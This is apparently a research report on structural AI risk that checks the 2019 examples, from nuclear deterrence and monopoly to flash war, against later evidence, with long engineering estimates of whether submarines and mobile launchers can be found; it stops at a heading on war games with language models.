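# How the first examples of structural AI risk have fared since 2019

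## The examples proposed in 2019 and how to check them

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises because the technology changes the incentives or options people face, or because existing incentives shape how people build and use it. Climate change is a familiar comparison, because burning fossil fuels warms the climate even though engines work as their makers intended and few drivers mean any harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea to AI policy in February 2019 with *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article in Lawfare, an American outlet on national security law. Both worked at the time with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The article gives seven examples, ranging from nuclear deterrence to a self-driving car. Other early writing added three more: very fast escalation between automated forces, a race between states, and authoritarian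 rule that AI makes harder to overthrow.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Most analysts in 2019 divided AI's dangers in two. Accident risk is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is harm from people using a system unethically, most clearly when they use it maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned forged video in politics and drones turned into bombs. People worried about accidents try to make systems interpretable, so that humans can see roughly why a system acts as it does, and robust, so that an error does not end in catastrophe. People worried about misuse think about who gets access to systems and whether some research needs review before publication.

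Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both approaches tend to stop at the last link in the causal chain, when earlier links may offer better places to intervene, but they did not reject either one. Their example was the First World War. On one prominent reading of its origins, European armies depended on railways whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves had to decide in haste, unsure what the others intended. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, but they may have helped to start and widen the war.

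The two authors drew two questions from this. The first is how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning leaders come under pressure to take risks. The second is how existing pressures, such as commercial or military competition, affect how people build and deploy AI.

They also contrasted the structural perspective with accident and misuse analysis, which each single out one agent, such as a careless engineer or a criminal, and suppose that the risk would have been much lower if that agent had behaved differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations "the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" by such a change. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. That assumption can serve as a single-actor test, which an example passes if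 the level of risk would have stayed about the same had one actor behaved differently.

### The seven examples of 2019

The nuclear example is the most developed. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Better collection and processing of data might let some states track missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. That would make it more feasible to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can launch them, which is called a counterforce strike. A government that fears such a strike has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe held that even if the fighting involved no AI, it would be correct to say that AI had raised the risk of nuclear war.

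The worry in cyber conflict is that AI will strengthen attack more than defence. States already face the cybersecurity dilemma, in which breaking into a rival's network for defence looks like preparing to attack. If the attacker's advantage grew, states would feel more pressure to break into each other's networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

The article gives three economic examples, each of them conditional. First, markets become monopolistic if AI brings increasing returns to scale, meaning that larger producers have lower unit costs or better products, so that markets favour a few firms. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the previous August, had described a feedback loop in which better AI attracts customers, customers supply data, and the data improve the AI. Firms that are already large also benefit because the service costs a great deal to develop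 but little to provide to one more customer. Second, workers lose their jobs if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital. Researchers often study this using occupational exposure, which estimates how much of a job's work AI can do or assist but is not a forecast that the job will disappear. Third, privacy erodes if AI makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

The remaining two examples concern how existing pressures affect AI. The first is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in early 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake before the crash because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The second is autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine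 speed". Military planners can feel they need such weapons even when they know the weapons are prone to accidents.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed less for this list than later readers have sometimes assumed. They attached no dates or probabilities to it, and they wrote that whether the nuclear scenario is plausible "remains to be seen". They said that the five examples in which AI alters incentives could lead to harm even if no accident takes place and "no one obviously misuses the technology", and added in brackets that crisis escalation or privacy erosion could also be malicious. The word "obviously" matters because some misuse comes to light only after years of investigation. They did not say that pressure excuses the people under it, and in the Uber case they identified who had switched off the brake and why. They argued that better engineers alone would not remove the pressure to trade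 safety for appearances, so regulation and liability had to change as well.

### Flash war, the race and authoritarian rule

"Flash war" is Paul Scharre's term for escalation between automated military systems that happens faster than humans can make decisions. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote about the danger in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He started from stock markets, where trading algorithms have caused crashes within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that humans would struggle to control escalation when systems interact so quickly. Dafoe's 2018 agenda also listed escalation faster than humans could manage as a route to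 great-power war, and his later chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* credits Scharre with the term.

Several early works discussed the interstate race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished an actual race from talk of one, and were concerned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Race framing, or describing AI development as a contest between states that one side will win, could therefore cause harm even without an actual race. Scharre made a similar argument about the phrase "AI arms race" in *Killer Apps* (2019). According to Dafoe's agenda, when being ahead brings large gains, each competitor in an actual race has reason to give up safety, transparency or accountability for a better chance of leading.

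The example of authoritarian entrenchment also comes from the agenda, where Dafoe called it "robust totalitarianism". He returned to it in a 2020 essay. Cheap sensors, lie detection and records of online behaviour would help a state find its opponents. Autonomous weapons would remove a check on dictators, who have so far needed officers and soldiers willing to obey. Dafoe allowed that the technology might also strengthen citizens, for example through surveillance that holds officials to account. This example fits the "structure" category less well than the other two, because a ruler who uses these tools to imprison critics is deliberately misusing them. The structural part is that the technology makes repression easier, which changes what many rulers can attempt.

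### How "structural" came to mean "nobody's fault"

In his 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe listed eight "structural sources of risk", including "unclear responsibility", "competitive incentives" and "irreversible achievements". There, confusion about who answers for a harm was a condition that made harm more likely, rather than the way to recognise a structural harm. Dafoe came closer to the second view in his 2020 essay, where he found it hard to fault any one person or group for negligence or malice in the sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change that followed the combustion engine.

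By February 2022, the introductory talk *How could AI governance go wrong?* presented accident, misuse and structural risk as three separate cases. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone warned against treating structure as a fixed category and described it as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. But they also sorted the examples by fault. They wrote that insecure nuclear forces, privacy erosion and monopoly "need not involve any malintent or incompetence", which sets those harms apart from accidents and misuse. Uber's crash, by contrast, involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives.

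"Need not" means that each harm is possible even if everybody is decent and capable. It leaves open whether real cases are like that. Clarke and Whittlestone also described misuse more narrowly, as use for a malicious purpose, where the 2019 article had said unethical use. A company that sells location data it had promised to protect, for example, acts unethically but without malice, so it commits misuse only under the 2019 definition.

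One reader of the post objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers must have realised that their choice would probably make the car less safe. A comment on the same page listed degrees of fault in law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance of harm, negligence about a chance one should have known, and true accident. Pressure from competitors could be present in any of these cases.

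The hardest wording appeared in April 2025 from Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, which is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Dafoe among the co-authors, grouped severe risks into misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. They described structural risks in three ways that do not coincide:

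- In their overview diagram, these are harms from multi-agent dynamics "where no single agent is at fault".
- In the accompanying text, they are harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.
- In a later section, they are harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that unfold slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

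Only the diagram is about blame. The wording about prevention resembles the single-actor test but is easier to satisfy. If one company's restraint would have halved a risk, that company could have changed the level of risk, but nobody can say its restraint would have prevented the harm. The condition about time fits flash war only if the years of deployment, rather than the seconds of escalation, count as the cause. Shah and colleagues also narrowed misuse to users acting against the developer's intent, which excludes a police force that uses a surveillance system as its maker intended. They discussed military AI under competitive pressure as a setting for mistakes, whereas the 2019 article had treated it as structural. They acknowledged that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps, and they set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions that a developer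 cannot supply.

Other definitions do not mention fault. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) attributes structural risks to interactions within the surrounding system, such as the rules that govern actors' incentives. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) treats competition between developers as a "risk factor", a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe. DeepMind's fourfold division is still used, for instance in *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

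### Three questions for each example

Each example involves several claims, so it should be checked separately whether the mechanism has appeared, whether the harm has appeared, and whether the example passes the single-actor test. In the nuclear case, checking the mechanism means asking whether sensors and software can find hidden forces and whether governments believe they can, since fear alone would create the pressure. The harm needs a separate check because a mechanism can operate for years without producing it, and because a harm can have other causes, as when a firm dismisses staff after a bad year and attributes the cuts to AI.

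The answer to that last question depends heavily on how many actors there are. Suppose *n* skiers cross a slope and each independently has a probability *p* of setting off an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty skiers and a 10% chance each, it is about 88%, and keeping one skier at home lowers it only to about 86%. With two skiers it is 19%, and keeping one at home lowers it to 10%. A risk that depends on thousands of employers may pass the test easily, while one that depends on two governments or a handful of frontier developers may not. Real actors also respond to each other, so one side's restraint can calm a rival, which lowers the risk further, or let the rival take advantage, which cancels the gain.

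| Example | Sign of the mechanism | Sign of the harm | Whose choice to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure second-strike forces | AI helps locate hidden weapons, or governments believe it does | Riskier nuclear postures, pre-emptive escalation | One nuclear-armed state |
| Cyber offence outrunning defence | Attackers gain more from AI than defenders | More damaging intrusions, faster escalation | One government or AI developer |
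| Monopoly | Costs fall or products improve with size | A few firms that newcomers cannot challenge | The leading firm |
| Labour displacement | Employers substitute AI for workers | Fewer jobs or lower pay | One employer |
| Privacy erosion | Personal data become cheaper to gather and analyse | Monitoring that people cannot avoid | One vendor or public agency |
| Safety cuts, as at Uber | Rivals' progress leads teams to drop safeguards | Injuries and deaths | One company or team |
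| Autonomous weapons | States field them because rivals do | Attacks that no commander intended | One military |
| Flash war | Automated systems react to each other faster than commanders can | Escalation that nobody ordered | One military |
| Interstate race | Governments cite a rival as the reason for haste | Neglected precautions, conflict | One government |
| Authoritarian entrenchment | AI lowers the cost of repression | Rulers who are harder to remove | One ruler or supplier |

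Passing the test does not clear anyone of blame. A person or organisation is culpable if it could have foreseen a harm and could have acted otherwise without too great a burden, but did not. The twentieth skier who ignores a warning sign is reckless, even though the slope would very probably have given way without him. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on culpability and AI, applies two methods for assessing foresight and burden more exactly. Under the risk-utility test in American product law, courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B* < *P* × *L*.

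The railways of 1914 can serve as a test case. The men who commanded the armies at least believed that the mechanism was at work. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II cancelled an order for general mobilisation, then restored it the next day after his advisers argued that a partial mobilisation would wreck the timetable for the full one. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia alone. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a movement. General von Staab, who had headed the army's railway section, later insisted that his trains could have managed it.

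War broke out within days, but that does not prove that railway timetables caused it. Alliances and ambitions might have led to war even if the armies had been slower, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered.

The result of the single-actor test depends on the actor. A stationmaster who refused to dispatch a train would have changed almost nothing. Nicholas might have gained some days by holding out, but every timetable in Europe would still have been in place for the next crisis. The German general staff could have done more. In 1913 it stopped updating its plan for a deployment against Russia alone, and a current plan would have given Wilhelm an alternative when he asked for one. Updating the plan was routine staff work, and a crisis that began in the east was not hard to foresee. So the general staff may have been culpable, even in the case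 Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to introduce the structural perspective.

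## Engineering estimates of whether nuclear forces can be found and destroyed

Like a general with a railway timetable in 1914, a government whose nuclear weapons could be destroyed in a surprise attack may lose the ability to act if it waits. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Then neither government gains from attacking, and each can wait and check when a warning system reports an attack.

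A simple inequality describes the pressure to strike first when those conditions fail. Suppose a government in a crisis puts the probability of a nuclear attack by its rival at *p*. It expects a loss *L* if it waits and the attack comes, and a loss *R* from retaliation if it strikes first. Striking first looks better once *p* × *L* > *R*. As long as both sides' forces can survive an attack, *R* is enormous, and *p* stays small because the rival faces the same calculation.

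If sensors begin to find one side's weapons, its rival has less retaliation to fear. The exposed government knows this, so it raises its estimate of *p* even if nobody has hostile plans. It can seldom disarm a stronger rival, so a full first strike may still look suicidal, and it is likely to take smaller steps first. It may scatter its launchers, let junior officers fire without further orders, or plan to launch on warning, firing when sensors report incoming missiles but before any land. Each step protects the force but makes war by mistake more likely. Horowitz and colleagues argued that governments worried about their second-strike capability will be the most willing to accept risky automation. Simulated crises offer some evidence on how decision-makers behave under such pressure, but the amount of pressure depends on what sensors and weapons can do.

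### What a disarming strike requires

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do at the same time: prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Missile silos stay in known places, but only a nearly direct hit destroys them. Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, are easy to destroy but hard to find. Submarines are even harder to find, and missing one could be fatal for the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

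An attacker could also try to cut the links between leaders and weapons. Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks were the most plausible way AI might threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 separate parts, and some states have prepared for their own systems to fail. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

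An attacker who is very likely to destroy any single target may still be unlikely to disarm a country. With a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the outcomes are independent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In practice, failures would tend to occur together, because one good decoy or wrong assumption about where launchers are hidden could save many of them. This makes the chance of destroying every launcher somewhat higher than 37%, but it also makes it more likely that many survive.

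### Submarines

Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, analysed a hypothetical American search for missile submarines in the home waters where Russia and China protect them (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). Each country's area covers about 3 million square kilometres. He assumed that five missile submarines were on patrol there, each in its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres. He also assumed that the United States knew the zones and sent two attack submarines into each.

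He also favours the hunter by assuming that an attack submarine always detects a target within 10 kilometres, never raises a false alarm, and meets no resistance. It moves at 10 kilometres an hour to stay quiet and sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Two boats therefore need 1,500 hours, about 63 days, to cover one zone.

That would be enough if the missile submarines stood still. But a moving submarine can enter water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it approaches 100% but never reaches it. The usual formula for this chance is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *t* is the search time and *T* is the 63 days needed for one full sweep. Stefanick's figures fit this closely. After about 180 days, the hunters have a 95% chance of having found any given submarine, but only a 77% chance of having found all five. After 60 days, the chance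 of having found all five is about 10%.

Sending ten attack submarines against each country would occupy twenty of the fifty that the United States had in 2022. The Navy would want those submarines for other work in a war, such as protecting its aircraft carriers. Stefanick concluded that the most plausible method was to follow missile submarines from when they leave port in peacetime, which would occupy much of the fleet for an unknown time. The task is far larger against American missile submarines, because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

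An underwater drone trailing a submarine would run out of energy and have to hand the trail to another drone, wherever the submarine happened to be. Stefanick assumed drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, which he considered generous for vehicles trying to stay hidden. With one drone every 10 kilometres over 10 million square kilometres, the attacker would need about 100,000 on station, and more in transit or under repair.

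AI could help with an earlier step, picking a faint submarine out of the noise. Passive sonar listens for submarines, and its software must classify sounds as targets or not thousands or millions of times an hour. A setting sensitive enough to catch quiet submarines overwhelms operators with false alarms. Stefanick reported that neural networks do best when combined with models of ocean physics, but still perform worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the background noise. He expected defenders to benefit at least as much as attackers, because defenders can keep fixed sensors in their own waters and collect years of local recordings for training. Defenders can also use AI to generate decoy submarine sounds, although playing a recording through a loudspeaker already works.

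In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and similarly judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Ocean warming may also make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it modelled.

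Other engineers expect much faster change. An article from City St George's, a university in London, argues that AI can combine weak signals from hundreds of cooperating drone vessels into a confident detection and forecast where a submarine will go next. According to Asia Times, the engineer David Stupples thinks this could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s. Asia Times also describes Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut enemy submarines' survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

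In the best-known prediction of transparent oceans, *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) at the Australian National University judged that science and technology would probably expose missile submarines by the 2050s. They based their study on a two-day workshop and on Intelfuze, a program for intelligence analysts. The group chose questions such as whether autonomous vehicles would become good enough to form a dense network of ocean sensors. Each question had two possible answers, and the group started each answer at 50% because it had no prior information.

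The experts then judged how one answer would affect another. For example, if underwater communication improved enough, they thought it "likely" (about 75%) that the vehicles would be good enough too. Intelfuze combined these judgements using subjective logic, a kind of probability theory that also records how unsure people are about each number. The team gave the result as between 75% and 90% in ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*. Better methods of hiding submarines lowered it only from 90% to 75%.

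Stefanick and the Australian group disagree less directly than their conclusions suggest. His forecast runs to about 2045, though he expected submarines to remain reliable beyond that, and theirs covers the decade after. The Australian group called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect a large object in the water, whereas Stefanick asked whether a navy could follow every enemy submarine through a long war while the enemy jammed, deceived and attacked the hunters. An ocean could therefore be transparent by the Australian group's definition and still hide a second-strike force.

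The two studies also used different kinds of evidence. Stefanick calculated from areas, speeds and detection ranges that other engineers can dispute one by one. Bradbury and colleagues combined opinions about broad fields of science, which is reasonable for a date so far ahead, but their software gives the output more precision than the opinions support. Stefanick's estimate deserves more weight for the next two decades. Any estimate for the 2050s is very uncertain, particularly if AI speeds up the science that both studies tried to foresee.

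### Mobile launchers

Radar satellites can detect trucks at night and through cloud, which makes them the obvious tool for tracking mobile missile launchers. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald designed several fleets of these satellites and ran repeated simulations, with random variation, to estimate how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many weapons would cover the area where it might be. He tested the system in model attacks on a rival with a comparable arsenal and on one with a smaller arsenal.

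MacDonald found that tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. The result would be fragile because countermeasures were cheap or already available, so he thought such satellites were unlikely to disrupt strategic stability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, said a defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or shoot down satellites in a crisis to open gaps in coverage.

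The price may fall, because satellites and launches have become much cheaper, as Fetter and Sankaran (2024) documented in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. A French imaging satellite of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million. Planet's current SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and takes far more detailed images. Reaching low orbit cost about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket. Both satellites are optical, and radar needs more power, so the same discount can't simply be applied to MacDonald's total. The savings came from smaller electronics and reusable rockets, and would have happened without AI.

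Satellites that take frequent pictures can also lose track of a moving vehicle between them. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to raise that to 30. Even if those 30 pictures were evenly spaced, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could drive 40 kilometres or disappear into a tunnel in the 48 minutes between them.

AI is most clearly useful for finding launchers. Winter-Levy said the United States probably gathers more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China displays its launchers in parades, so photographs for training recognition software are easy to get. Software that narrowed the area where each launcher could be would also reduce the number of warheads needed to cover that area.

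### China's forces and the attacks of 2025

China is the major nuclear power whose forces look most exposed. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates how exposed they are. It applies a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 to China's forces in 2025 and to those it may have in 2035.

China is building about 350 new missile silos, but outsiders found the silo fields on commercial satellite images, and American warheads are accurate enough to hit them. CSIS calculated that China should currently expect none of its silos to survive an American strike. Even if China fills the new fields with missiles that already carry warheads, no more than two or three would survive in 2035.

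China's mobile missiles are more likely to survive a strike if China has warning. In peacetime they sit in garrisons whose locations the United States can learn, and few would survive. On high alert they would disperse to underground sites. CSIS estimated that a strike in the 2030s could still leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. This estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that Beijing is cautious in judging how many of its warheads would work. Each warhead would have a yield of 425 kilotons, so even these could devastate American cities. CSIS compared the surviving force with the size of attack that advocates of missile defence hope to stop.

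Estimates for submarines depend on how noisy China's Type 094 boats are, which is disputed. CSIS describes them as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian submarines, and the sea-based force as probably not survivable. Stefanick cites Chinese sources that rate early Type 094s about as noisy as the American Los Angeles class. He also cites James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, who told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not count on finding these boats once a crisis had begun. Range is a separate weakness, since China's newest submarine missile cannot reach most of the United States from protected home waters.

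Two attacks in 2025 provided more practical evidence. In Operation Rising Lion, Israel spent years penetrating Iran's military, smuggled drones into the country and hunted missile launchers from the air. Israel said it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and had prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Ukraine's security service prepared Operation Spider Web for 18 months, hid small drones in cargo trucks and launched them at Russian airfields. The drones hit about 40 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Some experts said the attack damaged as much as 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

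Both operations did far better than most planners would have expected, but neither came close to disarming its target. By Israel's own count, Iran kept two-thirds of its launchers. Russia lost aircraft parked in the open, but its silos, submarines and mobile missiles were untouched. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is reassuring but only one case, and years without nuclear war provide little evidence about a small yearly risk.

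AI plays hardly any part in CSIS's explanation of these results, and most of the vulnerability would exist without it. Spies, smuggled drones and precise weapons account for the damage in Iran and Russia. Chinese silos are vulnerable because they cannot move and American warheads are accurate. Any vulnerability of Chinese submarines comes from their noise and from geography. The probabilities of detecting mobile launchers come from Wu's 2020 study, so AI enters only through the assumption that surveillance will improve.

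### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, which he attributes to expense. A country that strikes first needs interceptors to stop the few missiles that survive. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel a weapon that the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors must spend ten times as much as its opponent to keep up. If the interceptor cost $100,000 instead, building more of them would make sense.

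He expects AI to bring this about by doing the work of engineers, whose labor accounts for much of the price of aerospace equipment. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the country with the best AI. That country could then afford to fill low orbit with radar and laser satellites to find submarines and trucks, send underwater drones to follow the submarines, and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in space, all at the same time. A rival with weaker AI would still pay the old prices for every silo or submarine it added in response.

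Pimpale's numbers do not quite support the reversal. He forecasts a tenfold fall in price, but his example has the interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the buyer would still need extra interceptors to allow for misses and decoys.

The tenfold cut would also require more than automating offices and design teams. Two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on sales and administration, according to their accounts. If AI made both free, the companies would still have to spend the remaining 31% to 51% on production and materials, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale partly answers this with the example of a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing and can cost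 more than $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. A tenfold cut would require similar savings throughout the supply chain.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani addressed many of the same ideas three months before Pimpale published. They argued that even if costs fall, the defender can respond without matching the attacker's AI, since decoys, netting and faster trucks need little technology. Decoys are often cheaper than the interceptors they use up. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state could also bypass a perfect missile defence, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, to do this.

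They also object that an attacker could not be certain a strike would work. An attacker cannot rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine and launcher, and a president would have to trust untested software with the survival of the country's cities. Lalwani doubted that a leader would believe that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon, since that would also require certainty that the system had detected every deception.

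The strength of this objection depends on what the attacker would count as success. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because retaliation with the other 10% would be catastrophic. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way doesn't need to be certain of destroying every weapon, so AI that improves the odds from poor to fair might matter in a crisis.

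Winter-Levy conceded that there might be dangerous periods if AI gave one country new abilities faster than others could adapt. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when the US Navy for a time tracked Soviet submarines better than Moscow realised. Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and a rival could see them being built and have time to respond. Software that extracts more from data a country already collects could improve without anyone outside noticing. That seems more worrying, even though it would help mainly against mobile launchers and would leave most of the difficulty of finding submarines.

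### What governments have done about it

Fear of this technology can cause harm before any of it works. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents a theory of how both technical progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries take with AI in nuclear forces. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning.

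China's behaviour fits part of this. It is expanding its arsenal, and CSIS finds, from Chinese writing and the weapons China develops, that it has consistently wanted forces that can survive an attack. But CSIS also notes that experts have attributed the silos to a desire for great-power status or nuclear superiority. Silos are a poor way to survive a first strike unless the missiles are launched before the enemy's warheads arrive, and China had only three early-warning satellites in orbit when CSIS wrote. Launch on warning is in any case a Cold War practice that many nuclear powers already follow. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not rule out launch on warning.

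The evidence that AI drives these choices is much thinner. According to CSIS, Chinese strategists worry about American non-nuclear weapons, and Beijing has criticised Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as a bid for "absolute security". CSIS cites no official document that gives AI as the reason for a new silo or a higher state of alert. On the American side, Stefanick quotes the head of US Pacific Command, who told Congress in 2018 that the United States had to counter China's missile submarines because of their ability to strike. Governments keep most nuclear planning secret, so AI may play a part in reasoning that outsiders haven't seen. The evidence so far suggests that governments fear losing their second-strike forces, but it doesn't show how much AI contributes to that fear.

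Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an example of a change in technology that puts pressure on everyone. Under the single-actor test, however, one government's choices make a large difference to China's present weakness. Stefanick wrote that the survival of Chinese submarines depends partly on whether Washington assigns attack submarines to hunt them. CSIS traced China's exposure mainly to Beijing's decisions about its own forces, and found that launchers on high alert survive much better than those in their garrisons. Washington could build better shelters for its bombers, which would make its own forces safer without threatening China's ability to retaliate.

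## Models and experiments on escalation and competition

Even a perfect estimate of what sensors and weapons can do would not tell us how people and machines would behave in a crisis. Nuclear powers have had few crises to learn from. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it is also too early for an empirical assessment because militaries have only begun to add AI to nuclear systems. Researchers have instead used war games, mathematical models and laboratory experiments. These bear on two mechanisms behind the early examples. Speed might turn a small clash into a large one before anybody can stop it, and competition might make people or AI systems less careful.

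Models and experiments can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions produce it, but not how often it operates outside the laboratory, because the researchers chose the conditions.

### Flash war and the flash crash

Scharre argues in Foreign Policy that a military force gains an advantage by reacting faster than its enemy, so commanders hand more decisions to machines, and their rivals have to speed up as well. Once the systems on both sides outpace their commanders, a malfunction or a misreading could grow into a battle that nobody ordered.

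The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that automated trading had enabled and amplified the fall. Each program followed its own rules, but selling by some led others to sell. Prices began to recover after a leading futures market automatically paused trading for five seconds.

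Such an episode escalates because each side overreacts, and its speed leaves leaders too little time to correct this. Suppose each side answers an attack with one *k* times as large, so that after *n* replies the fighting has grown by a factor of *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 1.1, fifty replies make the fighting about 117 times as intense. Leaders have seven weeks to notice and stop if the replies come once a day, but less than a minute if they come once a second. If *k* is 0.9, the fighting dies out at any speed.

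The comparison with markets understates the danger in one respect, because no authority above two warring states can halt escalation the way a circuit breaker halts trading. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that without a way to halt automated escalation on all sides, putting humans in the loop may only delay it. The comparison also overstates the danger, because a sell order arrives almost instantly, while a drone or a warship has to travel and a military can run out of missiles. Cyberattacks, jamming and air defence come closest to the speed of a market.

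### War games with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game with AI and autonomous forces run by RAND, an American research organisation. The human players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, partly to signal their commitment to an opponent. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

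This is direct but very limited evidence for Scharre's mechanism. RAND called the study exploratory, and one game cannot separate the effect of speed from those of the scenario and the players. A stricter design is feasible. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023, varying what players with at least ten years' experience in national security knew about a rival's AI. A similar trial could vary how fast the weapons react.

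RAND's result also complicates the idea that nobody decides to start a flash war. The players did not intend the escalation, but they chose the settings themselves during the conflict, partly to show resolve.

### War games with language models

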